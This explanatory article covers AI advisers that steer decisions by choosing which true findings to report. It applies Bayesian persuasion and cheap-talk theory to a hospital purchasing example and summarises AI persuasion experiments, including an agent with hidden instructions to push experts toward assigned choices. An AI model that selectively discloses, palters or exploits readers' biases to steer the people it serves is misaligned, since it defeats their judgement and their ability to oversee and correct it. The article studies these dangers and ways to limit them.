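# Restricting an AI's Choice Among Messages to Limit Steering of Decisions

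## How an adviser that tells only the truth can still decide the outcome

Restrictions on message choice are rules about how an AI adviser picks what to tell people. They go beyond honesty rules, which require each statement to be true but let the adviser choose which true statements to make. An AI system that knows far more than its readers has to leave out most of what it knows, and those omissions can determine what they decide. Research on the problem comes partly from AI safety, where researchers worry that people will lose control of systems they depend on, and partly from economics, where the theory of Bayesian persuasion describes how a sender can shape a rational reader's decision by designing what to reveal.

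### One body of evidence, two honest reports

A hospital committee must decide whether to buy a bedside monitoring device. Its AI adviser has gathered 40 true findings from the trials, maintenance records and budget. Eighteen favour buying and 22 count against it, but the adviser's report has room for only five. If every finding carries the same weight, a committee that read all 40 would narrowly decide not to buy.

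The adviser can pick five of the 18 favourable findings in 8,568 ways, and five of the 22 unfavourable ones in 26,334. One report might tell the committee that the device caught failing patients earlier and that nurses learned it in a day, along with three similar findings. Another might focus on false alarms and the price of the service contract. Every sentence in both reports would be true. A report in proportion to the evidence would include about two findings for the device and three against, so a committee that took either one-sided report for a fair sample would wrongly believe that the evidence was unanimous. A shrewder adviser would include one objection to appear balanced, and it could choose four findings for the device and one against in 67,320 ways.

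The *adviser* is the AI system that sends the messages and knows more than the reader. The *decision-maker* is the person or body that reads the messages and decides, here the committee. *Steering* means choosing messages because of the decision they will lead to. A *selection rule* is the procedure that determines which of the available messages the adviser sends.

Whether an adviser is steering depends on why it chose its findings, so a lopsided report does not prove steering. If the adviser picks the five findings with the largest effect on patients, and all five happen to favour the device, it has not steered the committee. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and finds no consensus on which of them a definition needs. Steering, as used here,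 depends on intent. The paper defines intent without making any claim about machine minds. On its definition, a system intends an effect if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Steering does not require covertness or harm, so an adviser that chooses findings to get the committee to buy the device is steering even if it is open about this and buying is the right decision.

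An adviser can learn to steer a committee even if no one built it to sell devices. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained on human approval or clicks can score well by influencing the people who give them. A hospital adviser trained on committees' satisfaction ratings might learn to write confident, one-sided reports because they get higher ratings than muddled, accurate ones.

### Why tests of content miss selection

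A corrigible AI system leaves the people in charge able to question, overrule and change it. Many accounts of corrigibility forbid the system from manipulating those people, because their power to correct it is of little use once it has shaped the judgement they would use to do so.

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) describes a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. The photographs are all genuine, but the billionaire will not get through them all, so the valet can sway his decision by putting a few flattering or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. Armstrong thinks it would be better to present a representative cross-section, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to judge by and choose the cross-section on that basis.

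In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking the system what it is trying to achieve in the conversation, then following up with related questions. The system would either admit that it is pushing a belief, in which case its user could tell it to stop, or have to tell elaborate lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong replied that misleading a person with truthful answers is trivial. An AI valet could say, without lying, that it was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Wei Dai, another participant, raised a harder case, a system that is always honest but overrates certain kinds of argument and presents them very clearly. Its user could question it at length, get honest answers, and end up convinced of something wrong. This system would not be steering, because it is not aiming at a particular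 decision, but its user would be no better off than if it were.

Most standards for AI speech examine what a message contains. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for truthfulness rules, aimed to prevent "egregious untruths" while leaving systems free to put forward unconventional views. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The hospital adviser passes both tests, even though the committee can inspect only the five reasons it was given and not the other 35. Requiring the adviser to be polite, calm, or free of emotional appeals wouldn't change this.

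Content rules can limit steering in some cases. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote the conspiracy. But few true facts support a conspiracy theory, so a truth rule leaves a model little to say in its favor. Hard decisions tend to have true findings on both sides. The committee's question has 18 on one side and 22 on the other, and a truth rule excludes none of them.

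More fundamentally, the committee can't tell how an adviser chose its findings, however carefully it reads the report. One adviser might choose the five findings with the largest effects on patients, and another the five most likely to get the device bought, and both could send the same report, word for word. The advisers still follow different selection rules, which could have produced different reports if the evidence had been different.

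### Steering experts with an honest case

*Paltering* means misleading people with true statements. For example, a seller asked whether a car has ever broken down might palter by answering that it started first time all winter. The one-sided hospital report misleads in the same way on a larger scale.

A 2026 randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, comes close to testing this with an AI adviser. It gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what) a realistic task. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they spent about an hour using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate how an advisory programme had affected the farms in a fictional agricultural cooperative, and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. They had to make four decisions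 on method, such as which measure of productivity to use, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option while staying honest, to falsify nothing, and to give way if the data clearly pointed the other way.

In a trial summarized in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The summary contrasts these results with the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the important decisions.

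The agent's preference for the final recommendation was also set by a coin flip, and pushing that preference directly moved recommendations by only about 17 percentage points, which Herdağdelen and colleagues could not reliably distinguish from no effect. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This suggests that an adviser may have more influence by shaping the steps that lead to a conclusion than by arguing for the conclusion itself.

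The trial is small, and its analysis plan was registered only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. It also doesn't show paltering in the strict sense, because both options were defensible and nobody came away believing something false about the data. Some participants may have gone along without being persuaded. That distinction matters little to the committee, since the device gets bought either way.

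### How persuasive AI systems are

Researchers have mostly measured AI persuasion in politics, using systems that were not limited to five findings or strictly required to be truthful. The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them (seven turns and nine minutes, on average), and rated the statement again. The researchers randomised the model's strategy and training, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

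Models were most persuasive when told to supply information and evidence. They moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms and deep canvassing, a technique built on listening and sharing experiences, both did worse than that plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

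Extra training for persuasion, after a model's general training, made it as much as 51% more persuasive. The method that worked steered listeners through the choice of message. At each turn the model drafted at least a dozen replies, a second model predicted how far each would shift the listener's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted shift. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts differed less. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since the selector could choose only among replies written under a single strategy.

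Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate in the combination of model, training and prompt that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not the main source of persuasion, so a truth rule would probably not remove most of the danger. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones was not associated with more persuasion. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims very quickly. A model confined to true claims would presumably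 lose some of its material, but a system that knows 40 true findings would still have plenty to use.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), from a related team, compared AI with experts. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another test, people could keep a £1 bonus or give it to charity. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had a neutral chat. Those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity gave about 7 pence more than the neutral-chat group.

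In the same experiments, the AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its messages. When it was limited to human typing speed and about 50 words per message, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Listeners were poor at telling true claims from false ones. The effects also faded, from a shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team reached again five to ten months later.

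Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that leading models persuade people better than standard campaign advertisements do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinion. People can still resist some persuasion, however. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz-takers for correct answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to persuade them to choose right or wrong ones. The model succeeded 89% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 46% when arguing for the wrong one, compared with 85% and 35% for paid human persuaders. The participants could not look anything up, but their own knowledge evidently gave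 them some protection against wrong answers.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no sign that the persuasive power measured in studies has led to persuasion outside them.

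This is reassuring for politics. Kalla makes the good point that chatbots cannot force people into a persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies. That reasoning does not apply to the hospital, where the committee asked for the report, will read all of it, and has to vote. It won't help much that the effect would have worn off by next year. An adviser to professionals has the attention that political chatbots struggle to get. Although the coin-flip trial is small, it resembles the committee's position more closely than the eight-week experiment does.

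### Five ways to restrict the choice

In *outcome-blind selection*, the adviser chooses its five findings by a rule that ignores which decision each possible report would produce. A fixed form specifies, before the adviser looks at the evidence, what every report must contain, such as one finding each on benefit, harm, price, upkeep and alternatives. *Commitment* binds the adviser in advance to a selection rule that the committee knows, such as drawing five of the 40 findings at random. A two-sided rule requires the adviser to give the strongest case for buying the device and the strongest case against. A *checkable claims* rule allows only findings that the committee can confirm or refute without trusting the adviser.

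## Estimating how far a truthful adviser can move a decision

Before choosing among these restrictions, the hospital needs to estimate how much steering there is to prevent. Persuasion experiments give a rough idea, but their results depend on who took part and what they already knew. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) derives a limit for a reader who makes no errors of reasoning, knows that the adviser wants a particular decision, and knows exactly how the adviser chooses its messages. Even an adviser that never lies can move such a reader a long way.

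### A worked example

The model starts with a *state*, a fact that matters to the decision and that the reader does not know. Here the state is whether the device is good or bad, where "good" means that the 40 findings together justify buying it. With 18 findings for it and 22 against, this device is bad, but the committee doesn't know that. The committee's *prior*, the probability it gives to "good" before reading the report, is 0.3. It considers buying a bad device and turning down a good one equally serious mistakes, so it will buy if its *posterior*, the probability it gives to "good" after reading the report, is at least 0.5. The adviser wants the committee to buy whether the device is good or bad.

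Under commitment, the adviser announces its selection rule before looking at the findings. This rule, which economists call a signalling scheme, gives the probability of each message in each state. Suppose the adviser always reports "favourable" when the device is good. When the device is bad, it reports "favourable" with probability 3/7 and "unfavourable" otherwise. A favourable report on a bad device can still consist entirely of true findings.

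Imagine 100 devices coming before the committee under this rule. Thirty are good, and all 30 get favourable reports. Of the 70 bad ones, 3/7 get favourable reports, which makes another 30. A committee holding a favourable report therefore knows that it is looking at one of 60 devices, half of them good. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

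$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{favourable}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 3/7} = 0.5$$

That is just enough for the committee to buy. An unfavourable report can only come from a bad device, so it lowers the posterior probability that the device is good to zero.

The committee ends up buying 60% of the time. It would never buy with no report, and it would buy 30% of the time with full disclosure (a report that always reveals the state). Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for a prosecutor and a judge. The judge convicts 60% of all defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

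The adviser captures the whole value of the information, leaving the committee no better off. Of the committee's 60 purchases, 30 are mistakes, so it decides correctly 70% of the time, the same rate it would have achieved by reading nothing and refusing every device. Full disclosure would have made it right every time.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that what a sender can obtain typically doesn't depend on how an indifferent reader breaks ties. A committee at exactly 0.5 could refuse to buy, for example, but the hospital's adviser could cut the probability of 3/7 (about 0.43) to 0.42. This would leave the committee slightly in favour of buying and still sell the device 59.4% of the time.

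### Why the limit is 60%

Under the adviser's rule, the committee's posterior is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and zero with probability 0.4, which averages to the prior of 0.3. Every selection rule has this property when the reader is rational. If the committee expected the report to raise its opinion of the device on average, it should have raised its opinion already. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition *Bayes plausibility* and prove that rationality imposes no other limit, so every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior has a selection rule that produces it.

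The committee buys only when its posterior is at least 0.5, and its average posterior must equal the prior of 0.3, so it can buy at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. With a prior *p* and a buying threshold *t* above it, the limit is *p*/*t*. If the committee thought a bad purchase was four times as serious as a missed good one, its threshold would be 0.8 and the limit would fall to 37.5%, not far above the 30% of the time it would buy under full disclosure.

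Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an adviser with commitment gains at least as much as it could under any other form of communication, including those without commitment. So the hospital can use *p*/*t* as a ceiling for a rational reader even if it isn't sure how firmly the adviser is committed. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes conditions under which an adviser without commitment can reach the same result as one with it by choosing which of its experiments to disclose.

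### The general solution

For decisions with more options or more complicated interests, Kamenica and Gentzkow use a method called *concavification*. Draw a graph with the reader's belief along the bottom and the adviser's payoff from that belief up the side. For the committee, the payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on. By sending different messages with different probabilities, the adviser can get the average of several points on this graph, as long as the beliefs average to the prior. The best it can do is the height, at the prior, of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. In symbols,

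$$V(p) = \max_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\hat v(\mu)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\mu] = p$$

where *μ* is a posterior, *v̂*(*μ*) is the adviser's payoff when the reader holds it, and *τ* is the spread of posteriors that a rule produces. In the committee's case the string runs straight from 0 at a belief of zero up to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6.

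Where the string already touches the graph, the adviser gains nothing by informing the reader, but it can still do harm by withholding information. For example, a committee with a prior of 0.6 would buy without any report, so the adviser does best by saying nothing. The committee would then buy every time, whereas with full disclosure it would buy only 60% of the time.

The adviser does best by revealing nothing if the graph bends downwards throughout (concave), and by revealing everything if it bends upwards throughout (convex). Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a lobbyist and a politician who can choose any policy on a scale. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a mixture of what the facts support and a fixed agenda. When the facts have more than half the weight, the lobbyist discloses everything, however extreme the agenda. When they have less than half, the lobbyist discloses nothing.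 Bringing the two sides' interests closer doesn't always produce more information, because an adviser may need to reveal less to a reader who is easier to win over.

If the graph is a straight line, every rule gives the adviser the same payoff. For example, if the committee equipped a share of its beds equal to its probability that the device is good, and the adviser wanted as many sales as possible, the expected share would be 30% under every rule. The adviser's power in the original example comes from the jump at 0.5, so a hospital that can buy in stages may be harder to steer than one that must vote yes or no.

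The committee is also harder to steer if it has its own information. Suppose it can call a hospital that already uses the device and get a verdict that is right 80% of the time. With no adviser, it would follow the verdict, buy 38% of the time and decide correctly 80% of the time. If the adviser has to choose its rule without knowing the verdict, redrawing the graph shows that it can raise purchases only to about 43%. That is a gain of about five percentage points, compared with 60 when the committee had no verdict. The committee still decides correctly 80% of the time, so the adviser's report doesn't improve its accuracy.

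### Who chooses the rule

The adviser in the worked example was truthful, told the committee its rule and followed it. The committee still gained nothing because the adviser had chosen the rule. A purchasing department could easily miss this problem when an adviser certifies that devices meet a published standard. The adviser might apply the standard faithfully but have set it so that every good device passes, along with three in seven of the bad ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment include schools that choose a coarse grading policy and agencies that choose how to score hospitals.

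*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the advantage of knowing the state from that of proposing the rule first, and argues that most of the sender's leverage comes from the second. The researchers tested this with agents running on OpenAI's o3 model in a repeated persuasion game, with 12 runs of each version. When the same side always made the proposal, its payoff averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the sides took turns, the final proposer averaged 0.49. The researchers had instructed the agents to be rational and self-interested, so the runs are more a check on the theory than evidence of how a hospital committee would bargain.

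The simplest remedy is for the committee to write the reporting rule itself. If it can't, it can commit in advance to a stricter standard for buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that full disclosure becomes a possible outcome if the reader can commit to the adviser's least favoured action whenever any doubt remains. Real evidence seldom removes all doubt, but a weaker commitment also helps. Suppose the committee resolves, before the adviser picks its rule, to buy only when the probability that the device is good is at least 0.9. The adviser's best rule would then give favourable reports to all the good devices and about one in 21 of the bad ones. The committee would buy 33% of the time and decide correctly about 97% of the time, up from 70%. This depends on the committee keeping its resolution, which would be hard when a report left the probability at 0.8 and buying looked like the better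 choice.

### Language models as persuaders

Two groups have tested how close language models come to the ideal adviser described in theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) took claims from existing debate collections and had one model try to move another towards endorsing them. The reader, a small version of Meta's Llama, gave its position on a seven-point scale. Across 475 cases, the strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the reader by 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. The corresponding shifts were 0.14 and 1.04 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. The stronger models also varied their messages more as the conversation continued, which Cheng and You read as a sign of planned disclosure.

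They then trained an even smaller Llama model by rewarding it for successful persuasion. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also became more persuasive with two readers it had not trained against. The effect of a message depended heavily on the reader. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved a Mistral model by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. All of these models are well behind today's best, so the figures are weak evidence of the most that an adviser could achieve now.

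Cheng and You base their experiment on Bayesian persuasion, but the reader sees the persuader's message without being told the rule behind it. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader includes the rule in the message by describing how honest it is likely to be. For example, a car seller might tell a buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller is lying. A buyer who believes this can apply Bayes' rule. The same statement from the hospital's adviser would raise the committee's probability estimate from 0.3 to only about 0.35. To change the decision, the adviser would have to put its chance of misleading the committee at 43% or less.

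He and colleagues compared four approaches to persuasion. Some persuaders set out the calculation, others made the same argument in everyday language, one followed simple conversational instructions, and one used emotional appeals and other rhetoric. In 1,000 scenarios run with DeepSeek-V3.1, where the persuader knew the reader's payoffs, readers accepted 98% of the offers with calculations, 85% of those in everyday language, 21% of the simple ones, and 38% of the rhetorical ones.

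Sound reasoning explains only part of this success. In a separate test, readers who had been taught the theory accepted 80% of offers with correct calculations and 56% of those with wrong ones, but they also accepted 75% when the calculation was irrelevant to the decision. He and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the authority that a calculation lends to a message. Tripling the harm from a bad choice cut acceptance of the calculated offers from 96% to 31%, as one would hope, but acceptance of the everyday-language offers fell only from 58% to 50%.

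Most of this evidence comes from models persuading models. In the human part of the study, 25 AI researchers compared pairs of messages without knowing which method had produced each one, and they preferred the Bayesian messages 63% of the time. A more basic problem for the hospital is that nothing required He and colleagues' persuaders to keep to the odds they quoted. An adviser that can invent its own selection rule while writing a message can claim to be committed to the rule without being bound by it.

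### Readers who are not perfectly rational

In laboratory experiments, people roughly follow the theory. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, had participants play a game in which the receiver guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn containing two blue balls and one red. The sender wanted the receiver to guess red whatever the ball's colour, and chose a rule for sending messages before seeing it. Receivers guessed red more often when the evidence for it was stronger. Senders did best by partly hiding the truth when the ball was blue, though the most profitable rule was slightly more truthful than the theory predicts.

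The reason is that people want better than even odds before they act. Fréchette and colleagues cite two other experiments in which receivers at a posterior of 0.5 made the choice the sender wanted only about half the time. If the hospital committee behaved like that, it would buy the device 30% of the time under the adviser's rule, no more often than under full disclosure. To sell more often, the adviser would have to offer better evidence. If the committee bought reliably only at a posterior of at least 0.6, the adviser could sell the device at most 50% of the time instead of 60%, and the committee would decide correctly 80% of the time.

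Human senders also made mistakes that an AI adviser might learn to avoid if it were trained on the outcomes of its reports. In the published version, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) describe a "commitment blindness" that led some senders to reveal too much when their information was verifiable and too little when it was not.

Other departures from rationality help the adviser. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, collect several formulas for how people misjudge evidence. A conservative reader ends up somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior. A more flexible formula, due to the economist David Grether, can be written in terms of odds:

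$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{strength of the evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the message is when the device is good than when it is bad. For a rational reader, *α* and *β* both equal 1. A reader with *α* below 1 neglects the base rate (here, that most devices are bad). A reader with *β* above 1 gives the report too much weight, and one with *β* below 1 gives it too little.

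The adviser and the reader may also not share a prior, as the model assumes. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies senders and readers who start from different beliefs, and an adviser may be able to create such a difference. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models *framing* as wording that carries no information about the state but shifts the reader's prior before the message arrives. For example, an introduction about the hospital's proud record of innovation might shift the committee's prior.

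The table applies these errors to the committee, assuming that 30% of devices really are good and that the adviser knows its reader's error and picks the best rule for exploiting it.

| Situation | Committee buys | Committee decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| Rational reader | 60% | 70% |
| Conservative reader, moving three-quarters of the way to the correct posterior | 53% | 77% |
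| Reader who makes too little of the report (*β* = 0.5) | 43% | 87% |
| Reader who partly neglects the base rate (*α* = 0.5) | 76% | 54% |
| Reader who makes too much of the report (*β* = 2) | 76% | 54% |
| Reader whose prior is too low, at 0.2 | 48% | 83% |
| Reader whose prior framing has raised to 0.4 | 77% | 53% |

A rational committee can ignore a report, so at worst it gains nothing from one. But the credulous committees in the table do worse than they would with no adviser. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly note that if persuasion systematically harms readers, that suggests they are not fully rational. For the hospital, 60% is not a safe upper estimate, because a modest amount of base-rate neglect, or a prior raised by a tenth, takes the figure past 75%.

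The hospital also cannot count on a particular bias to always protect it. Cheng and colleagues cite a result by de Clippel and Zhang that, within a broad class of updating errors, none is better for the sender than another in every persuasion problem. Conservatism, for example, protects a sceptical committee from a flattering report but would make an enthusiastic committee slow to respond to bad news.

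An adviser can learn to allow for these differences. Cheng and colleagues built a persuasion game from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and trained small models to persuade simulated readers with a variety of biases. These models shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% further on average than models trained only on rational readers, even when the reader was GPT-5-mini. Dütting and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could also estimate the effect of framing. When it predicted how an outdoor-clothing company's slogan and description would shape customers' beliefs, its answer came very close to the combined judgement of 55 people. They then had language models rewrite the text while an algorithm found the best selection rule for it, and the new versions scored higher with the simulated customers.

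A real committee may have to work out the adviser's rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a reader who learns the rule through repeated interactions, and bounds how much the adviser loses compared with the case where the reader knows the rule from the start. The bound is looser when there are more possible messages and tighter when the reader's best actions are easier to tell apart. In the paper's example of a safety alert system, the schemes designed for such readers used fewer signals. An adviser that wants to persuade therefore has some reason to keep its rule simple enough to learn. But a hospital that buys one monitoring system every ten years will never see enough reports to learn even a simple rule.

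## What changes when the adviser cannot bind itself to a rule

The adviser that sold the device 60% of the time had committed to a reporting rule in advance. AI advisers usually read the evidence before writing the report, and the committee has no easy way to hold them to an earlier promise. Economists study this situation with two models. In *cheap talk*, the sender can send any message without penalty, and the reader cannot check it. In *voluntary disclosure*, the sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A hospital report contains both kinds of message. The committee could look up the price of a service contract, but it couldn't check a remark that the evidence is "promising on balance".

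### Cheap talk

Suppose the adviser can offer only its opinion and wants the committee to buy whatever the findings show. It would recommend good and bad devices alike, so a rational committee would learn nothing from the recommendation and, with a prior of 0.3, would never buy. The committee would be no worse off than when the adviser chose its own rule, but the adviser's sales would fall from 60% to zero.

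Cheap talk can carry some information if what the adviser wants depends partly on the facts. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. To apply their model to the hospital, suppose the committee is choosing what share of its beds to equip. The evidence supports some share *ω*, which the adviser knows, and the committee considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The committee wants to match *ω*, while the adviser wants *ω* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If *b* = 0.04, the adviser always wants a share four percentage points higher than the evidence supports. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen share and the share it wants.

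The adviser can't credibly report the exact value of *ω*. If the committee believed the adviser's numbers, the adviser would add 0.04 to them. The committee would learn to subtract 0.04, the adviser would add more, and the committee could no longer infer *ω* from the exact numbers. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone) the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains *ω*. The committee then equips the share at the middle of that interval.

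The intervals follow from a single condition. When *ω* lies exactly on the boundary *t*ⱼ between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its preferred share must be halfway between them:

$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging this shows that each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length *ℓ*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *ℓ* has to be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. The largest number of intervals that satisfies this is

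$$N = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+\frac{2}{b}}\ \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For *b* = 0.04 the expression inside them is about 3.07, which gives four intervals, with lengths of 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The adviser can in effect tell the committee that the right share is below 1%, between 1% and 18%, between 18% and 51%, or higher. In the last case the committee equips 75.5% of its beds, whether the evidence supports 52% or 99%.

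A small bias therefore destroys a lot of information. The committee's typical error (the root of its average squared error) is about 11 percentage points, compared with 29 if it had no advice. The adviser is also worse off, with an expected loss about nine times what it would be if it could bind itself to report the truth. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.12 allows two, and at 0.25 or above no information gets through. These are upper limits, because there is always an equilibrium in which the committee ignores the adviser. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired a flaw in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

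### Why silence can force the facts out

Now suppose the adviser holds a test result that it can show or withhold but cannot fake. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), traces this approach to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. The result shows how many of the hospital's 100 beds the evidence justifies equipping, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the adviser wants as many equipped as possible.

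If the adviser says nothing, the committee might start by assuming the average, 50. But an adviser with a result above 50 would have shown it, so silence means a result below 50, which averages 25. An adviser with a result above 25 would then show it too, and the committee's guess would fall to 12.5. This repeats until the committee takes silence to mean zero and the adviser shows every result except the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*.

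If facts are verifiable, the adviser in the original yes-or-no decision would prove that a good device was good. The committee would take silence as proof that a device was bad, so the result would be the same as under full disclosure. The committee therefore does better with an adviser that can't commit to a rule. To get bad devices accepted, the adviser has to make good ones look the same as bad ones, but without a commitment it will show proof that a device is good whenever it has it.

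Unravelling depends on the committee knowing that the adviser has the result. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody ran the test, and the adviser has no way to prove this. An adviser with no result is silent, and the average in that case is 50. An adviser with a poor result is also silent, and the committee's guess *x* has to cover both:

$$x = \frac{50 + \frac{x}{100}\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{1 + \frac{x}{100}}$$

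The solution is about 41. The adviser hides every result below that, so a device that deserved five beds gets 41. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites Dye (1985) for the general point that silence becomes ambiguous when evidence is not always available.

The hospital has given its adviser a similar excuse by limiting the report to five findings. The committee expects to hear nothing about the other 35, so it can't treat a missing finding on false alarms as suspicious. Five favourable findings also prove very little, since the adviser could produce them whenever at least five of the 40 were favourable.

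Unravelling gives even less protection if the adviser decides which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, by Itai Arieli and Colin Stewart, studies a sender that runs tests in private and discloses only the results it likes, while the reader doesn't know how many tests it could run. Suppose the adviser can test the device once or twice, with equal probability, and designs a test that passes every good device and 32% of bad ones. It runs the test as often as it can and shows the committee one pass if it gets any. About 43% of bad devices produce a pass, the same rate as under the adviser's best rule with commitment, so its sales return to 60%.

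### What people do in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested both models with the ball-and-urn game described earlier, using 384 students at New York University. The sender announced a reporting rule, then saw the colour of the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The computer used the announced rule with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, which determined how committed the sender was. The sender could send any message in half the versions of the game, and in the other half could withhold the colour but not misstate it.

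The researchers measured information as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. A value of 0 means the receiver learns nothing useful, and 1 means it always guesses correctly.

| Messages | Commitment | Theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unverifiable | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Unverifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
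| Verifiable | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Verifiable | 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Verifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

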